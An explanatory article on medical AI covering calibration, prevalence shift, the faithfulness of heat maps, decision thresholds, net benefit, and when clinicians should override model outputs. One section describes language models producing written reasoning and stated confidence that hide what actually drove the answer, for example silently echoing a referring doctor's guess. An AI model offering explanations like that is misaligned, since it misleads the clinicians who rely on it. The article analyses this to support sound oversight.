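# When a medical AI's confidence, explanation and clinical relevance disagree, and when an expert should override it

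## What confidence, explanation and clinical relevance each measure

Medical AI systems take in a scan, a blood result or a patient's record and return a diagnosis, a risk of disease or a suggested next step. Radiologists use them to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain, and a clinician usually sees the output and decides what to do about it. The clinician can ask how confident the model is, whether the explanation shows what drove the result, and whether acting on the result would help the patient. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others, and the case for overriding the system depends on which answer is poor.

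In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model to check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and the lung shrinks away from the chest wall. The model correctly reports a collapsed lung on one film with 92% confidence. But the heat map highlights a chest drain, the plastic tube a surgeon inserted the day before to let the air out. The output is confident and correct, but the reason for it is bad, because the drain is there only because somebody had already found the collapse. The output also changes nothing, because the team is already treating the patient. The same model may well miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no drain.

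### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its output. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats it as the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Medical risk models usually give the probability that the patient has the disease instead. When there are only two possible answers, it is easy to convert one to the other. For example, a model that gives an 8% probability of a collapsed lung has 92% confidence that there is none. A chatbot that writes "almost certainly pneumonia" is also expressing confidence, but less precisely.

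The number on the screen is a claim, and calibration is the check on it. A model has perfect calibration if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the outputs it gives at confidence p, the share that are right is p. Out of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, for example, 80 should be right. No real model is perfectly calibrated, and no finite set of cases could prove that one was. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. This average is called the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

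Calibration is a property of a group of outputs, and it can differ between groups. Nobody can check the 92% against one patient's film, since that lung either has collapsed or hasn't. Suppose the invented model has issued 100 reports at 92% confidence and 92 of them are right, which is excellent calibration. Eighty of the films show a drain, and 78 of those reports are right. The other 20 show no drain, and 14 of those reports are right. For patients whom nobody has treated yet, reports issued at 92% confidence are therefore right only 70% of the time. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the term moderate calibration for the overall agreement and strong calibration for agreement at every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as practically unachievable.

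Discrimination measures only how well a model ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) expresses this as the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are badly wrong. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every prediction of a prostate-cancer model by ten. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and would reasonably decline a biopsy. Conversely, if 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is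 perfectly calibrated overall but cannot distinguish between patients.

Some systems display an uncertainty estimate beside the probability. A separate estimate is useful because a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer, which makes the failure hard to spot, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists. One common method runs the same image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time. Another compares the answers of several separately trained models. If the answers vary widely, the image may be unlike anything in the training data. Such a mismatch is a sign of distribution shift, a difference between the patients, equipment or labels a model learned from and those it handles in use.

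### What an explanation explains

A clinician may see four kinds of explanation. The most common in radiology is the heat map, or saliency map, a coloured overlay on the image regions that the method identifies as contributing to the output. Grad-CAM, the usual method, traces the output back to the network's last image-processing layer and estimates which regions contributed most, producing a coarse blob. Models that work from patient records more often come with feature weights, which show how much each input, such as age or white-cell count, contributed to the predicted risk. One method for these, SHAP, estimates each input's effect across many combinations of the other inputs and uses those effects to divide the total fairly among the inputs. A system may also show similar cases, which are past films with known diagnoses that the model rates as close to the new one. The fourth kind is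 the written reasoning that language models produce.

Faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties of an explanation, and both matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

The heat map on the chest drain is implausible, since no radiologist diagnoses a collapsed lung from the tube. It may still be faithful: if the model did rely on the drain, the map explains the model's output correctly and is useful as a warning that the model is flawed. If the same model still relied on the drain but the map followed the edge of the lung, a radiologist would accept it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* rates this plausible but unfaithful map as arguably the greater worry, because nobody can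 tell it from a faithful one by looking at it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could see that the explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring faithfulness requires a test on the model itself. One such test, erasure, removes whatever the explanation credits and runs the model again. If painting the drain out of the film lowers the output from 92% to 30%, the heat map had found something that drove the output. If the output stays at 92%, the map was probably highlighting the wrong thing. Erasure assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse. Because any explanation simplifies the model, they expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable and ask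 for a graded measure.

An unfaithful explanation can still help people make better decisions. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would trust the better-looking explanations and so decide better, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Better performance by clinicians who see explanations therefore does not show that the explanations are faithful.

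Written reasoning needs particular care because language models write convincingly whether or not the text reflects how they reached the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that such text can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations or on evidence that does not support the answer.

### Clinical relevance and the decision threshold

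An output is clinically relevant if acting on it would improve the patient's care or outcome. That depends on what the doctor would have done anyway and on what the treatment can achieve, so an accurate output can still be clinically irrelevant.

Decision theory gives the probability of disease above which treatment is justified. Treatment here can mean surgery, a drug, a biopsy, a referral or closer monitoring. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, the average net benefit of treatment is pB − (1 − p)H. This is zero when p/(1 − p) = H/B, and the value of p that solves this equation is the decision threshold, t. Above t, treatment does more good than harm on average. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who adopts it considers a missed case nine times as bad as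 an unnecessary intervention.

The threshold depends on medical facts and on people's values. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient at 10% risk of a heart attack, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would drop to 5%. Doctors also weigh the same harms differently. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries, using a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, arrived at thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%.

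A test result matters only if it could change whether the patient is treated. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth doing only in between. The patient with the chest drain is well above the upper threshold, and the surgeon would leave the drain in whether the model reported 92% or 12%. A model that measured whether the collapse had grown since yesterday would be more useful, because a growing collapse might mean the drain is blocked.

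To judge a model over many patients, researchers use net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (patients with the disease whom the model flags), FP is the number of false positives (patients without the disease whom the model flags), and n is the total number of patients. The weight t/(1 − t) equals H/B from above and converts the harm of a false positive into units of true positives.

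Take 1,000 patients, and a model that flags 180 of them, 80 correctly and 100 wrongly. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111:

0.080 − 0.100 × 0.111 ≈ +0.069

That is worth as much as finding 69 sick patients in the thousand without a single false alarm. At a threshold of 50% the weight is 1:

0.080 − 0.100 × 1 = −0.020

The outputs have not changed, but at this threshold the hospital would do better to switch the model off. The break-even threshold is about 44%.

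A positive net benefit isn't enough. The model has to beat two crude policies, intervening on nobody (net benefit zero) and intervening on everybody. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, so the model misses 20. At a threshold of 10%, intervening on everybody has a net benefit of zero, and the model does much better. At 2%, where a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, intervening on everybody has a net benefit of 0.082 and the model 0.078. The hospital should not use the model at that threshold, even though its net benefit is positive.

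This example keeps the same 180 flags at every threshold, as a yes-or-no alarm would. A model that outputs probabilities flags different patients at each threshold, so its calibration directly affects its net benefit. If the prostate model's predictions were divided by ten, it would flag nobody at a threshold of 10%, because a patient would need an original prediction of 100% to reach it.

### Overriding, deferring and relying

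An override is a clinician's decision to act against the model's output. A deferral rule has the system pass a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a borderline bone-marrow cell that a model scores at 52% for a plasma cell and 48% for a precursor B-cell. Plasma cell counts help doctors decide whether a patient has myeloma and needs chemotherapy. If the system reports only "plasma cell", doctors cannot see that the two scores were nearly equal. With a deferral rule, the system would send the cell to a pathologist.

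Overreliance, or automation bias, means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting it when it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls an override corrective if the model's output was wrong and detrimental if the output was right.

All of these labels require the true diagnosis, which the clinician does not have at the time. By this count, a doctor who always follows a model that is right 95 times in 100 will overrely five times, even though following it may have been reasonable each time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which people can get good results from an accurate system merely by accepting everything it outputs. Measuring reliance fairly therefore requires both how often clinicians follow correct outputs and how often they override wrong ones.

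The table sets out the main ways in which confidence, explanation and relevance can disagree. Its examples are invented, like the chest-drain case.

| Confidence | Explanation | Acting on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, but wrong | Plausible | Harms | 95% for pneumonia, heat map on a shadow in the lung; the shadow is a tumour, and antibiotics delay the diagnosis |
| High and right | Faithful, shows a bad reason | Changes nothing | 92% for a collapsed lung, heat map on the drain that is already treating it |
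| High and right | Faithful, shows a bad reason | Helps | 90% for a broken hip, heat map on a label that marks films from the emergency department; the patient needs surgery |
| High and right | Plausible but unfaithful | Helps | Written reasoning for sepsis cites a fever, yet deleting the fever from the record leaves the output as it was; the patient needs antibiotics |
| High and right | Faithful, shows a sound reason | Changes nothing | 97% for a rib fracture that healed years ago, in a patient who has come in with a stroke |
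| Low | Faithful, shows a sound reason | Helps | 20% for a bleed in the brain, heat map on a faint but real bleed; at a threshold of 5% that is ample reason for another scan |

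## Why the three come apart: the theory

A system can produce every disagreement in the table while working as designed. Training sets the confidence, a separate calculation produces the heat map or written reasoning, and neither step includes what the patient stands to gain or lose.

### How training produces confidence

An image classifier gives a raw score to each answer on a fixed list. The usual last step, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model has three possible answers (pneumonia, collapsed lung and heart failure) and, for one chest X-ray, scores them 4, 1 and 0. Pneumonia gets about 94%, and the other two share the remaining 6%.

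The probabilities have to add up to 100% whatever the film shows, and softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A tumour that looks little like any of the three might score 1, −2 and −3. Every score is lower than before, but the model still gives pneumonia 94%. Many chest X-ray models avoid part of this problem by giving each finding its own yes-or-no probability, so all of them can be low at once. Even these models give every finding a probability when the film is unlike anything in their training data.

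Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 when that probability is 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. The answer is right in all three cases, so accuracy doesn't change, but training keeps pushing confidence up because doing so lowers the penalty. Confident errors incur a large penalty (4.6 if the correct label gets 1%), which ought to limit the network's confidence. But a large network can learn to classify nearly every training film correctly, which leaves almost no errors to penalise.

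Guo and colleagues gave this account in 2017 to explain why neural networks at the time were overconfident. They trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on photographs it had not seen fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on those photographs rose because the network was assigning worse probabilities to its answers. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, though the experiments could not establish that size was the cause.

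In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that the networks they trained were almost always well calibrated on their own training images. On new images, the calibration error grew by no more than the error rate did. For example, a network that has effectively memorised its training set is close to 100% confident and close to 100% right on those images. If it stays just as confident on new images but is right on only 85% of them, its calibration error is about 15 percentage points. Carrell and colleagues observed this pattern in experiments, mostly on pictures of cars and trucks, and do not claim that it always holds.

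Large networks are not always overconfident, however. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models were underconfident on everyday photographs similar to their training data, and that results from such photographs carried over poorly to four sets of medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are still overconfident on medical images. This was true of every model tested, and larger models were no better. Calibration therefore depends partly on how a model was trained, and a hospital cannot infer it from the model's age or accuracy.

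### The same score in a different clinic

A model that is perfectly calibrated in one place can also be badly wrong in another. Suppose a model was calibrated in an emergency department where 20% of patients have a disease, and it gives a patient an 80% chance of having it. Among 10,000 patients there, 2,000 have the disease and 8,000 do not. If 16% of those with the disease and 1% of those without it get this score, that makes 320 patients with the disease and 80 without it. So 320 of the 400 patients who get the score have the disease, which is 80% and matches the score.

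Now the hospital moves the model to a screening clinic where 2% of patients have the disease. Of 10,000 patients, 200 are sick and 9,800 are not. As before, 16% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones get the score, which makes 32 sick patients and 98 healthy ones. The model still shows 80% for these 130 patients, but only 32 of them, or about 25%, have the disease.

The calculation is shorter in odds. The score is 16 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, and this figure is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards:

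emergency department: 1/4 × 16 = 4, which is a probability of 80%

screening clinic: 1/49 × 16 ≈ 0.33, which is a probability of about 25%

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the general formula for converting a score r from an old prevalence π to a new one π*:

new probability = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

A higher r always gives a higher result, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, and a hospital that checked only these after the move would not notice a problem. But at a decision threshold of 50%, a patient with a displayed probability of 80% would be treated even though the true probability, 25%, is below the threshold.

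The conversion assumes that each disease produces the same kinds of images in both places, and that only how common each disease is may differ. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) state this condition in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Screening often breaks it, because people without symptoms tend to have smaller and earlier disease. The likelihood ratio then changes, and the 25% is wrong too.

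Prevalence also explains why a chest drain affects the model's score. Suppose that 75% of the training films with a drain show a collapsed lung, and 25% of the films without one do. A well-calibrated model has to start from odds of collapse of 3 to 1 when it detects a drain and 1 to 3 when it does not. If an untreated patient's film shows no drain, and the lung's appearance is three times as common with a collapse as without one, the odds are 1/3 × 3 = 1, or 50%. If a recovering patient's film shows a drain, and the lung's appearance is three times as common without a collapse as with one, the odds are 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the model gives both patients a score of 50%.

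In the training hospital both figures are correct, because a drain there is evidence of a collapsed lung. They become wrong when drains and collapsed lungs no longer occur together at the same rate. Kina and Petersen tested the model on a set with equal numbers of every combination of drain and collapsed lung, and found it overconfident on films with a drain and underconfident on films without one.

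### What a heat map adds to the score

The link between confidence and heat map is exact for one common type of network. Its last image-processing layer produces many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, each recording where in the image a visual pattern occurs. The chest X-ray network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) has 1,024 of these maps, each 10 cells by 10. The network averages each map, multiplies each average by a weight for the disease in question, then sums the results and adds a constant.

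Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the feature maps, w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights, and b for the constant. The class score z, which the network turns into a probability, is

z = w₁ × mean(A₁) + w₂ × mean(A₂) + … + b

A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum, so the network could just as well combine the maps cell by cell and average at the end:

M = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

z = mean(M) + b

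M is the class activation map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a way to show which parts of an image led to the answer. The class score is the average of the map plus a constant.

Different maps can produce the same confidence. Suppose the four cells of one map hold 8, 0, 0 and 0, so all the evidence is in one corner, while those of another hold 2, 2, 2 and 2, so the evidence is spread evenly. Both average 2. If the constant is zero and the model gives a yes-or-no probability, both films get 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, even though the first map might come from a drain in the corner of the film and the second from a haze over both lungs.

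The map shows where the evidence lies, which the confidence score does not, but it cannot show whether that evidence is good. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a spatial rearrangement of the score, because the same feature maps and weights produce both. A radiologist who sees 88% beside a bright patch on the lung may feel that two findings agree, but both display the same finding. A confident false alarm also needs strong evidence from somewhere in the image, and in their data it usually lay inside the chest, as it did for correct findings. A 10 by 10 grid also cannot show which object in a cell mattered. If a drain crosses the edge of the lung, the same cell lights up whether the model responded to the drain or to the lung edge.

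*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to other networks by replacing the fixed weights with gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a cell of a feature map changed slightly. It averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, adds the weighted maps together, and sets every negative cell to zero. For the averaging network above, the result is the class activation map, rescaled and with its negative cells set to zero.

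Dropping the negative cells hides the evidence against the diagnosis. A map of 12, −4, 0 and 0 averages 2, so it gives the same 88% confidence as the map of 8, 0, 0 and 0, but Grad-CAM shows only the 12. Software then usually rescales the map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. After rescaling, a map of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 looks identical to the map of 8, 0, 0 and 0, although its confidence is 53% rather than 88%.

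Grad-CAM can point to the wrong place in networks that do not average their feature maps, because such networks may give each cell its own weight. For example, if a single feature map has values of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and cell weights of 3, −1, 0 and 0, the first cell adds 6 to the score and the second subtracts 2. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average weight, 0.5, which gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. It highlights the first two cells equally, although the second counted against the diagnosis. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead. They prove that, for a network with a single layer of weights after its feature maps, the corrected map shows exactly what each place contributed.

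### Why written reasoning need not report the cause

A heat map is at least computed from the numbers that produced the score, but written reasoning is not. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text before it. Training rewards text that resembles good medical writing, and a doctor's explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis mentions cough, fever and a shadow on the X-ray. Once "pneumonia" appears in the text, a model can produce that explanation regardless of how the word got there.

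Suppose a referral letter reads "breathless since Tuesday, heart rate 115, suspected pulmonary embolism", meaning a blood clot in the lung. The model answers "pulmonary embolism" and correctly explains that breathlessness and a fast heart rate are typical signs. If the model answers "pneumonia" without the words "suspected pulmonary embolism" in the letter, and cites the same two signs, then the referring doctor's guess determined the first answer. The explanation didn't mention that guess, so a consultant could mistake a repetition of the referring doctor's opinion for an independent second opinion.

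When a model is asked for its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can influence the answer. But the referral letter still comes before both, and it can influence which symptoms the model discusses and what it concludes, even if the reasoning never mentions it. Checking whether this happened requires an erasure test like the deletion above.

The same goes for confidence stated in words. When a language model writes "I am 90% certain", it generates the 90% as text, like the rest of its response, and the figure need not match the probability the model assigned to its answer. One passage can therefore contain a confident tone, a stated percentage and a list of reasons, none of which measures how the model reached its conclusion.

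### From the label to the patient

A model learns to predict its labels, which are rarely what a doctor cares about. In the public NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues used, software took the labels from radiologists' reports. A perfect model of those labels would give the probability that a report mentions a collapsed lung. Radiologists write reports to answer the referring doctor's question, so they may leave out a known old scar or mention a treated collapse only to say that it is unchanged. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that some of their model's "false alarms" on the NIH films were real findings that the labels missed.

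Other labels are also proxies for the outcome. A billing code records that someone diagnosed a condition and charged for it, so a patient who never saw a doctor counts as healthy. A radiologist's outline of a visible lesion shows that the lesion is there, but not whether it would ever have harmed the patient.

Expert opinion is also a stand-in for the patient's true condition. Gitau argues that a model that scores 94% against expert labels agrees with a professional consensus 94% of the time, which doesn't mean it is right about the patient 94% of the time. In his example, the WHO criteria for myeloma require plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. If two cells in a sample of 100 are borderline, one pathologist may count 9 plasma cells and another 11. When the label is decided by majority vote, it no longer shows that they disagreed.

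Using real outcomes as labels would help, but outcomes also depend on the care patients received. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with diabetes straight to intensive care, and nearly all of them survive. A model trained on deaths will correctly predict a low risk for these patients. If a doctor sent one of them home because of that prediction, the patient would lose the care that made the risk low.

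Even if the label were the disease itself and the calibration were perfect, the output would supply only p in the net benefit of treatment, pB − (1 − p)H. It would not supply B, the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, or H, the harm of treating one who doesn't. For example, two patients might each have a lung nodule that the model gives a 60% chance of being cancer. The first is a fit 55-year-old. If surgery has a benefit of 9 units when the nodule is cancer and a harm of 1 when it is not, the net benefit is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = +5. The second is a 92-year-old with severe heart failure. If her benefit is 1 and her harm is 4, the net benefit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. The same 60% therefore justifies surgery for the first patient but rules it out for the second. If the second patient has also said that she wants no more operations, that settles the matter, and this information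 is not in the scan.

A separate rule for turning probabilities into decisions has to account for the harm of each error. Godau and colleagues recommend weighting each possible error by the harm it would do and choosing the decision with the lowest expected harm. Of the 53 papers they examined that used the same medical image collections as their own study, roughly three-quarters reported no decision rule. Godau and colleagues assume that these papers used the most probable answer. With two possible answers, this means a threshold of 50%, which treats missing a cancer as exactly as bad as a false alarm.

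### What recalibration and more data can mend

Recalibration works best on overconfidence or underconfidence that affects all cases alike. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, which developers choose using labelled cases kept out of training. Dividing the scores of 4, 1 and 0 by two lowers pneumonia from 94% to 74% and leaves it as the top answer. Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut one newer model's calibration error on everyday photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. More training data can also help. If Carrell and colleagues are right, anything that narrows the gap between a model's performance on training cases and on new ones also limits its calibration error.

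A correction fitted on one set of images may make a model's calibration worse on another. When Hekler and colleagues heavily corrupted the photographs, one model was calibrated worse with temperature scaling than without it. This is probably because the model was underconfident on clean images, so the scaling raised its confidence, and its accuracy then fell sharply on the corrupted ones.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in prevalence. With two possible answers, a score of 50% stays at 50% whatever number the developer divides by, but it should drop to about 7.5% when prevalence falls from 20% to 2%. The correction has to shift every score by a constant as well. Godau and colleagues show that a hospital can calculate the shift from an estimate of its own prevalence, without labelling any new films, as long as the disease looks the same there. This is probably the easiest correction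 available, yet only one of the 53 papers mentioned recalibration.

A known shortcut can be partly corrected. Kina and Petersen recalibrated films with and without a drain separately, to a common prevalence. The two groups get different corrections, so this changes how patients rank against each other. The AUROC rose from 0.23, much worse than guessing, to 0.73 on films where the drain was misleading, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on films where it was a correct clue. That change is worthwhile for a hospital worried about untreated patients, though each test set had only 100 films. The method also requires someone to know that drains are the problem and to record whether each new film shows one. Adding films of untreated collapses would help, but adding more films from the same hospital would not remove the shortcut, because drains and collapsed lungs would still appear together.

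Where experts disagree, recalibration can move a model's confidence further from the experts' actual spread of opinion. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial data set for *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* in which experts would split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, and used the majority vote as the label. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against the labels from 3.3% to 1.1%. Against the spread of opinion, the error rose from 6.3% to 9.6%, because the correction raised confidence as if the experts all agreed. The remedy is to keep the individual opinions. In their experiments, using one randomly chosen expert's answer per case worked about as well as using the full set, although the medical opinions in those tests were simulated.

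Neither remedy gives a classifier an answer that is missing from its list. Developers have to add the answer, with examples, or build a way for the system to decline. The class score equals the average of the map by arithmetic, whatever the weights. Better training might therefore move the bright patch from the drain to the lung edge, but the patch would still be the score in another form. Recalibrating a language model's probabilities does not change its written reasons.

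Better outcome data could narrow the gap between what a label records and what matters for the patient, especially for lesions that may never cause harm. But the model would still have no information about a drain that a surgeon put in this morning unless someone connected it to this morning's notes. The 60% estimate for the 92-year-old may already be perfectly calibrated, but the decision also depends on whether she wants surgery, which someone has to ask her.

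## When an expert's override should reduce harm: the theory

A doctor can use the same decision threshold to judge whether to treat and whether to override a model. The doctor should override the model when evidence it lacked moves the probability of disease across the threshold. If the probability stays on the same side, the doctor should let the output stand, even if the new evidence looks striking.

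### One patient and one new finding

Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and gives an 80% probability of bacterial pneumonia. The hospital's doctors give antibiotics above a threshold of 20%, so they regard a missed pneumonia as four times as bad as a needless course of treatment. Then a blood result that the model never had comes back and points away from pneumonia. About 12% of patients with pneumonia get such a result, compared with 80% of patients without it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15. The model's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying gives

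4 × 0.15 = 0.6, which is a probability of 37.5%

The patient should still get the antibiotics, because 37.5% is above 20%. A doctor might well feel that the finding refutes the model, since it has more than halved the probability.

The answer changes if the model is overconfident. If only 60% of this hospital's patients with an output of 80% turn out to have pneumonia, the starting odds are 1.5 to 1:

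1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225, which is a probability of about 18%

Overriding is right in this case. A stronger result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05, would justify an override in both cases, because the probability would fall to about 17% if the 80% is accurate and to about 7% if the true probability is 60%.

To find out how strong a finding must be to justify an override, the doctor can divide the threshold odds (here 0.25) by the model's odds. The finding's likelihood ratio must be below 0.0625 if the model's 80% is accurate, and below about 0.167 if it means 60%. With the original blood result, the output should stand as long as the model's 80% means more than 62.5%. A doctor without local calibration figures has to guess whether it does.

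An override close to the threshold gains little. If a needless course of antibiotics counts as 1 unit of harm and treating a real pneumonia as 4 units of benefit, treatment at an 18.4% probability of pneumonia has an average net benefit of 0.184 × 4 − 0.816 × 1, or −0.08. Withholding it therefore avoids a net harm of less than a tenth of a unit. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* includes the option of getting more data before deciding, which would be better here. If a harmless further test detected 90% of pneumonias and wrongly flagged 20% of patients without one, treating only the patients who tested positive would have a net benefit of about +0.50.

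The evidence also has to be information the model didn't have. If the blood result was in the record the model used, the 80% may already reflect it, and multiplying the odds by 0.15 would count it twice. Related findings cause a milder version of the same error. For example, a normal temperature is weaker evidence against pneumonia if the model had a normal white-cell count, because the two often go together. The correct likelihood ratio is the one for patients with the same model inputs.

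Sometimes the doctor knows something that changes the threshold instead. If the patient once had a severe allergic reaction to the only suitable antibiotic, treatment is more dangerous and the threshold might rise to 50%. The 37.5% is then too low to justify treatment, so the doctor should override even though the model's probability was accurate.

### A policy for many disagreements

A hospital also needs a general policy for when the expert and the model disagree. Letting the expert prevail in a given type of disagreement reduces harm only if the expert's errors in those cases do less total harm than the model's would.

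Suppose an expert and a model disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis in 100 cases, and the expert is right in 40 of them and the model in 60. Following the expert every time would produce 60 errors, compared with 40 for the model, so if every error does equal harm, the hospital should follow the model.

An expert with this record may still be nearly as accurate as the model. If the 100 disagreements came from 1,000 cases, and both were right in 840 of the other 900 and wrong in 60, the model would be right in 900 cases overall and the expert in 880. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in 940. Deferral algorithms are designed to capture part of that gain.

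When errors do unequal harm, the same 40 wins can support opposite policies. In the pneumonia example, a missed case counts as 4 and a needless course as 1. If the model favours treatment in all 100 disagreements and the expert opposes it, letting the expert prevail spares 40 patients a needless course but misses 60 pneumonias:

40 × 1 − 60 × 4 = −200

If the model opposes treatment and the expert favours it, letting the expert prevail treats 40 pneumonias that the model missed, at the price of 60 needless courses:

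40 × 4 − 60 × 1 = +100

So this hospital should let the expert add treatment but not withhold it. To reduce harm by withholding treatment against the model's output, experts would have to be right more than 80% of the time, while to reduce harm by adding it they need to be right only more than 20%. Both figures follow from the 20% threshold, because if experts who oppose treatment are right 80% of the time, 20% of those patients have pneumonia, and at that rate treating and not treating do equal harm on average.

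The result also depends on how the hospital defines the class. In 20 of the 100 disagreements in which the expert opposed treatment, the expert might have had a fact that the model lacked, such as the blood result. If the expert was right in 18 of those 20, overriding gains 18 × 1 − 2 × 4, or +10. In the remaining 80, the expert was right 22 times, and overriding loses 210. A hospital could therefore let experts withhold treatment only when they can name the missing fact. It should be cautious about a class of 20, because two more errors would reduce the gain to zero.

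### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for such exceptions in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person would abandon that prediction on learning that the professor had just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it, but everybody knows that they make going out much less likely. If the formula gives 90%, and a fresh break is a hundredth as common among people who go to the cinema as among people who stay at home, the odds that he goes fall from 9 to 0.09, or a probability of about 8%.

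An ECG electrode could be a medical example of a broken leg. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of a lung nodule, and a nurse points out that the patient was wearing a round electrode on exactly that spot. Anybody can check this, and it explains the shadow on the film almost completely. A radiologist's feeling that the shadow "looks harmless" is different because it is based on the same film the model analyzed. Only her record in similar disagreements can show how much weight that feeling deserves.

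Meehl, who also worked as a psychotherapist, did not think that exceptions would make clinicians better predictors overall. He believed that clinicians have abilities that are hard to duplicate, because they are human beings like their clients, but that plain prediction was a poor way to show them. A meta-analysis published by Grove and colleagues in 2000 supported him. It covered 136 studies that compared clinicians' informal predictions with statistical ones, and the clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of them, according to a summary by Meehl quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

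The other 95% includes ties as well as wins for the formula. The studies covered many fields besides medicine and came long before current AI systems. Their comparison of clinicians with formulas also doesn't settle whether a clinician who has the formula's prediction should sometimes depart from it. Still, the studies are a good reason to distrust a policy of letting the expert prevail by default.

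Broken-leg exceptions do occur, but a clinician can easily see too many of them. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician overrides it in 20 that she considers exceptions. If the model was wrong in only four of those 20, she corrects four errors and creates 16, and accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. Such mistakes are likely if, as London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), professionals routinely overestimate their ability to predict and undervalue statistical methods.

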